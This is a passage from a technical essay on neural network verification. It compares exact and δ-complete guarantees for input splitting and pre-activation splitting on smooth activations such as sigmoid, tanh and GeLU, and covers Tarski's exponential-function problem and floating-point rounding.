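Ugare and colleagues write that input splitting is δ-complete for any activation function, as Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues proved in *Optimization and Abstraction* (2019). They add that splitting on tanh and sigmoid activations "cannot yield complete verification", although it can still improve the bounds. These two claims use different standards of completeness, and most of the difference between the methods disappears when both have to meet the same one. The claims alone therefore don't establish that GenBaB could run forever on problems that input splitting would settle.

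### Exact and δ-completeness

An exactly complete verifier always terminates, returning a proof if h(x) > 0 on the whole input box and a true counterexample if not. Liu and colleagues list termination as a separate requirement because a program that never returns "unknown" may run forever.

A δ-complete verifier always ends with either a proof or an input where h(x) ≤ δ. That input may be a true counterexample or a near miss, such as an image on which the correct class leads by at most δ. The tolerance applies only to counterexamples, so a proof still means h is positive everywhere. If the minimum of h lies between 0 and δ, either answer is acceptable.

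The idea comes from Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*. They study sets of equations and inequalities, and relax an equation such as x = 0 to |x| ≤ δ. Without this tolerance, no algorithm can solve all such sets if they may contain the sine function. They prove that an algorithm exists for the relaxed problem whenever the variables have bounded ranges and the functions are computable, as sines and exponentials are. They also argue that the tolerance does little harm in practice, because a system that a tiny perturbation would make unsafe should hardly be considered safe.

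### Input splitting with a tolerance

Anderson and colleagues' verifier, Charon, uses gradient descent to search a box for a counterexample, then tries to prove the property on the box, and splits the box in two if both attempts fail. Anderson and colleagues could not guarantee that this procedure ends, because gradient descent may miss a counterexample however small the box becomes, so they let the search stop at any input with h(x) ≤ δ.

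Their proof rests on two assumptions about the diameter of a region, the largest distance between two of its points. Every cut must shrink the diameter of the box at least by a fixed factor λ < 1, and the computed set of outputs may be at most K times as wide as the box. If the original box has diameter D, the set of outputs is less than δ/2 across after k cuts, where

k > log_λ(δ / (2KD)).

At that depth, if the search returns an input x with h(x) ≤ δ, the run ends. If it returns one with h(x) > δ, every point in the computed set of outputs is close enough to the network's output at x that h stays above 0, so the bounding step verifies the box. Anderson and colleagues tested Charon only on ReLU networks, but their termination proof does not depend on the activation function.

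Keeping each cut away from the edge of the box is not enough to satisfy the first assumption, despite the paper's claim, because a verifier that always bisects x₁ never gets the diameter below the width of x₂. Bisecting the longest of n edges does work, with λ = √(1 − 3/(4n)), or 0.92 for five inputs, but the guarantee still gives no useful bound on running time. For five inputs between 0 and 1, K = 10 and δ = 0.01, the formula allows 104 cuts on every path, which could mean 2^104 boxes.

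### The role of the margin

For smooth activations and linear bounds, the curvature rule leads to a more precise result. The argument is an original derivation, not a published theorem. Suppose that every input interval in a box has width at most w:

1. A first-layer range is at most w times the sum of the neuron's absolute weights.
2. An activation function with slope at most S widens a range by a factor of at most S. By repeating steps 1 and 2 through the layers, every range in the network is at most a constant times w.
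3. By the curvature rule, every bounding line is within a constant times w² of its curve.
4. The slopes of the lines are limited too, so the total error at the output is at most Cw² for some constant C.

The computed lower bound is therefore at most Cw² below the true minimum of h on the box. Let m be the minimum of h over the original input box, which is the margin by which the property holds. If m is positive, the verifier proves the property on every box with Cw² < m, so it finishes after finitely many cuts. A margin four times smaller requires boxes half as wide, which can mean 2^n times as many boxes.

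If m is negative, h is negative on some small region around the minimum. A verifier that evaluates the centre of every box will find a counterexample there if it splits all boxes of one size before any smaller ones. Charon finishes one half before it starts the other, so without a tolerance it could keep splitting forever in a half where the minimum is exactly 0.

In the remaining case, m = 0, input splitting may run forever. Take h(x) = GeLU(x) + c on [−1, 0], where c is exactly the depth of GeLU's dip, about 0.17. Then h is 0 at the bottom of the dip, near x = −0.752, and positive everywhere else. Unless a midpoint falls exactly on the bottom, the verifier keeps splitting the interval around it without finding a proof or a counterexample. With δ = 10⁻⁶, the verifier needs at most eight bisections, because h is below δ everywhere within 0.002 of the bottom.

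The same thing happens if the requirement is h(x) ≥ 0 and the property holds with no margin. For example, h(x) = σ(2x) + σ(−2x) − 1 is 0 for every x. Its computed lower bound approaches 0 with more cuts but never reaches it, because a line can't coincide with a sigmoid over an interval.

### The same argument for pre-activation ranges

Ugare and colleagues are right that activation splitting isn't exactly complete for sigmoid and tanh. A ReLU verifier can finish with an exact linear program, even when the minimum is 0, but a sigmoid verifier can't because splitting never makes a sigmoid linear. Input splitting isn't exactly complete either, and both methods fail on σ(2x) + σ(−2x) − 1 ≥ 0.

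Pre-activation splitting can also be guaranteed to finish if a tolerance is allowed. The following argument is again an original derivation. Suppose the verifier has cut every neuron's range into pieces of width at most w, so that each subproblem assigns one piece to each neuron. The verifier bounds each subproblem with a linear program whose variables are the inputs, the pre-activations zⱼ and the neuron outputs yⱼ. The constraints keep every zⱼ inside its piece and every yⱼ between its two lines, and link the layers by their exact weighted sums.

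Let v be the minimum that the linear program finds, and x the input at which it finds it. Now run the real network on x. Its first-layer pre-activations agree with those in the linear program, because the weighted sums are exact. Each first-layer output differs from yⱼ by at most a constant times w². Later layers multiply these differences by limited weights and slopes and add errors of the same size, so h(x) differs from v by at most C′w² for some constant C′. There are three possible results:

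- If v > 0, the subproblem is proved.
- If the linear program has no solution, no input satisfies the split conditions, and the verifier can discard the subproblem.
- If v ≤ 0, then h(x) ≤ C′w². Once the pieces are so narrow that C′w² ≤ δ, x is an acceptable counterexample.

Pre-activation splitting is therefore δ-complete if it eventually narrows every range and the bounding step makes full use of every split condition. Its worst case can still be far worse than input splitting's, as in the network with 2 inputs and 47 neurons.

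A theorem by Gao and colleagues supports the same conclusion. It concerns an algorithm that can split the interval of any variable in a system of equations and removes parts of the intervals that cannot contain a solution. The algorithm is δ-complete exactly when the removal step never enlarges a box, never discards a true solution, and never keeps a box that interval arithmetic can rule out. In the full-space formulation the neurons are variables, so the theorem should cover splitting on them together with the inputs, although Gao and colleagues do not discuss neural networks.

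Their tolerance has a different meaning, however, because it loosens every equation. Each neuron's output may be wrong by δ, and these errors can add up to much more than δ at the network's output. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, distinguish a tolerance on the output from a tolerance on every neuron, and leave the relation between them to future work.

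### Shortcuts that can stop the search from converging

In GenBaB, Shi and colleagues bound each subproblem using bound propagation with Lagrange multipliers instead of solving a linear program. This can in principle reach the same value as the linear program if both ends of every range have a multiplier and the optimiser finds the best values. Leaving the other ranges unchanged after a split does not by itself invalidate the argument, because each neuron's range still shrinks when the verifier splits that neuron. But the verifier then relies entirely on the multipliers to relate the neurons to one another.

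The earlier example with two GeLU neurons shows what happens if they don't. Both pre-activations equal x, which lies between −1 and 1, and the verifier has to prove that GeLU(z₁) − GeLU(z₂) stays below 0.1. After a few cuts, one subproblem has z₁ in [0.5, 1] and z₂ in [−1, −0.5]. It contains no input, since z₁ and z₂ are always equal. With every multiplier at 0, the verifier ignores this and evaluates its lines over the whole input box. At x = 1, the chord for z₁ reaches 0.84 and the tangent at z₂ = −0.75 is about −0.17, so the upper bound on the difference is about 1.01.

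Further cuts never bring the bound below 0.7, because the chord stays above 0.77 at x = 1 and the tangent below 0.05, however narrow the two ranges become. The multipliers can lower the bound without any more cuts. The subproblem requires z₁ − 0.5 and −0.5 − z₂ to be at least 0, so the verifier may add β times each of them to its upper bound. Since z₁ = z₂, the two terms add up to −β. With β = 1 the bound drops to 0.01, and the verifier can discard the subproblem. An optimiser that starts β at 0 and takes a few small steps may never reach a value that large.

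A branching rule that never selects a particular neuron can also prevent convergence. In the same example, one cut of z₂ left the upper bound at 0.341 or worse. Further cuts of z₂ do not improve the bound, even with optimal multipliers, because one subproblem always contains x = 0 and z₁ keeps its full range.

A verifier that uses a score such as BBPS splits the neuron with the best estimated improvement after one split, which doesn't guarantee that every neuron is eventually split. Input splitting has the same weakness if the verifier chooses coordinates by a score. The verifier can restore the guarantee by periodically splitting the widest pre-activation range or, for input splitting, the longest edge of the input region.

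### An open problem about exact answers

Neither kind of splitting is exactly complete. Exactly complete algorithms exist for ReLU networks, but Isac and colleagues knew of none for sigmoid and tanh networks in 2023. They link the question of whether one exists to a problem that the logician Alfred Tarski posed in the 1950s, which was still open when they wrote. Tarski asked whether an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers that uses addition, multiplication, comparison and the exponential function.

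An algorithm for Tarski's problem would also verify any sigmoid or tanh network exactly, because y = σ(x) is equivalent to (e^x + 1)·y = e^x, and tanh has a similar form. This result doesn't cover GeLU because its formula contains the error function.

For the other direction, Isac and colleagues assume that an exact verifier exists and use it to build an algorithm for Tarski's problem. They first construct the logarithm from activation functions. For x between 0 and 1,

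ln x = σ⁻¹(x) − 2 tanh⁻¹(x) + ln(1 + x).

Logarithms turn products into sums, so the construction also provides multiplication. Isac and colleagues then derive a restricted exponential function, which is known to be enough for the equivalence. The last term of the formula requires a third activation function, NLReLU, defined as ln(ReLU(x) + 1), which few networks use. The equivalence therefore holds for networks that may combine all three functions with ReLU. For networks with only sigmoid and tanh, exact verification might be possible even if Tarski's problem has no solution. Isac and colleagues also cite a proof that it is possible for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer.

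The convergence argument above shows that input splitting with exact arithmetic settles a property h(x) > 0 on a box whenever the minimum of h is positive or negative. An exact algorithm would only have to add a way to recognise a minimum of exactly 0, which no amount of splitting can distinguish from a very small positive one. Allowing a tolerance removes the need for this distinction. Isac and colleagues cite a result that computing a network's largest or smallest output to within a tolerance is NP-complete for both sigmoid and ReLU networks, like exact ReLU verification.

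### Rounding errors

Computers store most numbers only approximately. In 32-bit arithmetic, numbers just above 1 are about 10⁻⁷ apart, and a bound may combine millions of rounded operations. Rounding can therefore turn a slightly negative bound into a positive one, which makes the proof invalid. Liu and colleagues leave this problem out of their survey.

Gao and colleagues handle rounding by using intervals that have floating-point endpoints and always contain the true value. Such a verifier rounds lower limits down and upper limits up. Its proofs remain valid, but the extra width lowers the final bound by some amount r, so it can prove only properties whose margin exceeds r. It also can't shrink an interval below the spacing between neighbouring floating-point numbers. In practice, then, δ has to be larger than the accumulated rounding error, or the verifier may again run without end.

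The alternatives are exact arithmetic, which is slower, and checking the results afterwards. As an example of how hard checking can be, Gao and colleagues cite the project to verify the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Validating the numerical calculations was the hardest computational part of that project and was still unfinished in 2012. dReal, a δ-complete solver described in *Descriptive Control Theory* (2014), produces a logical proof with its answers so a separate program can check them.
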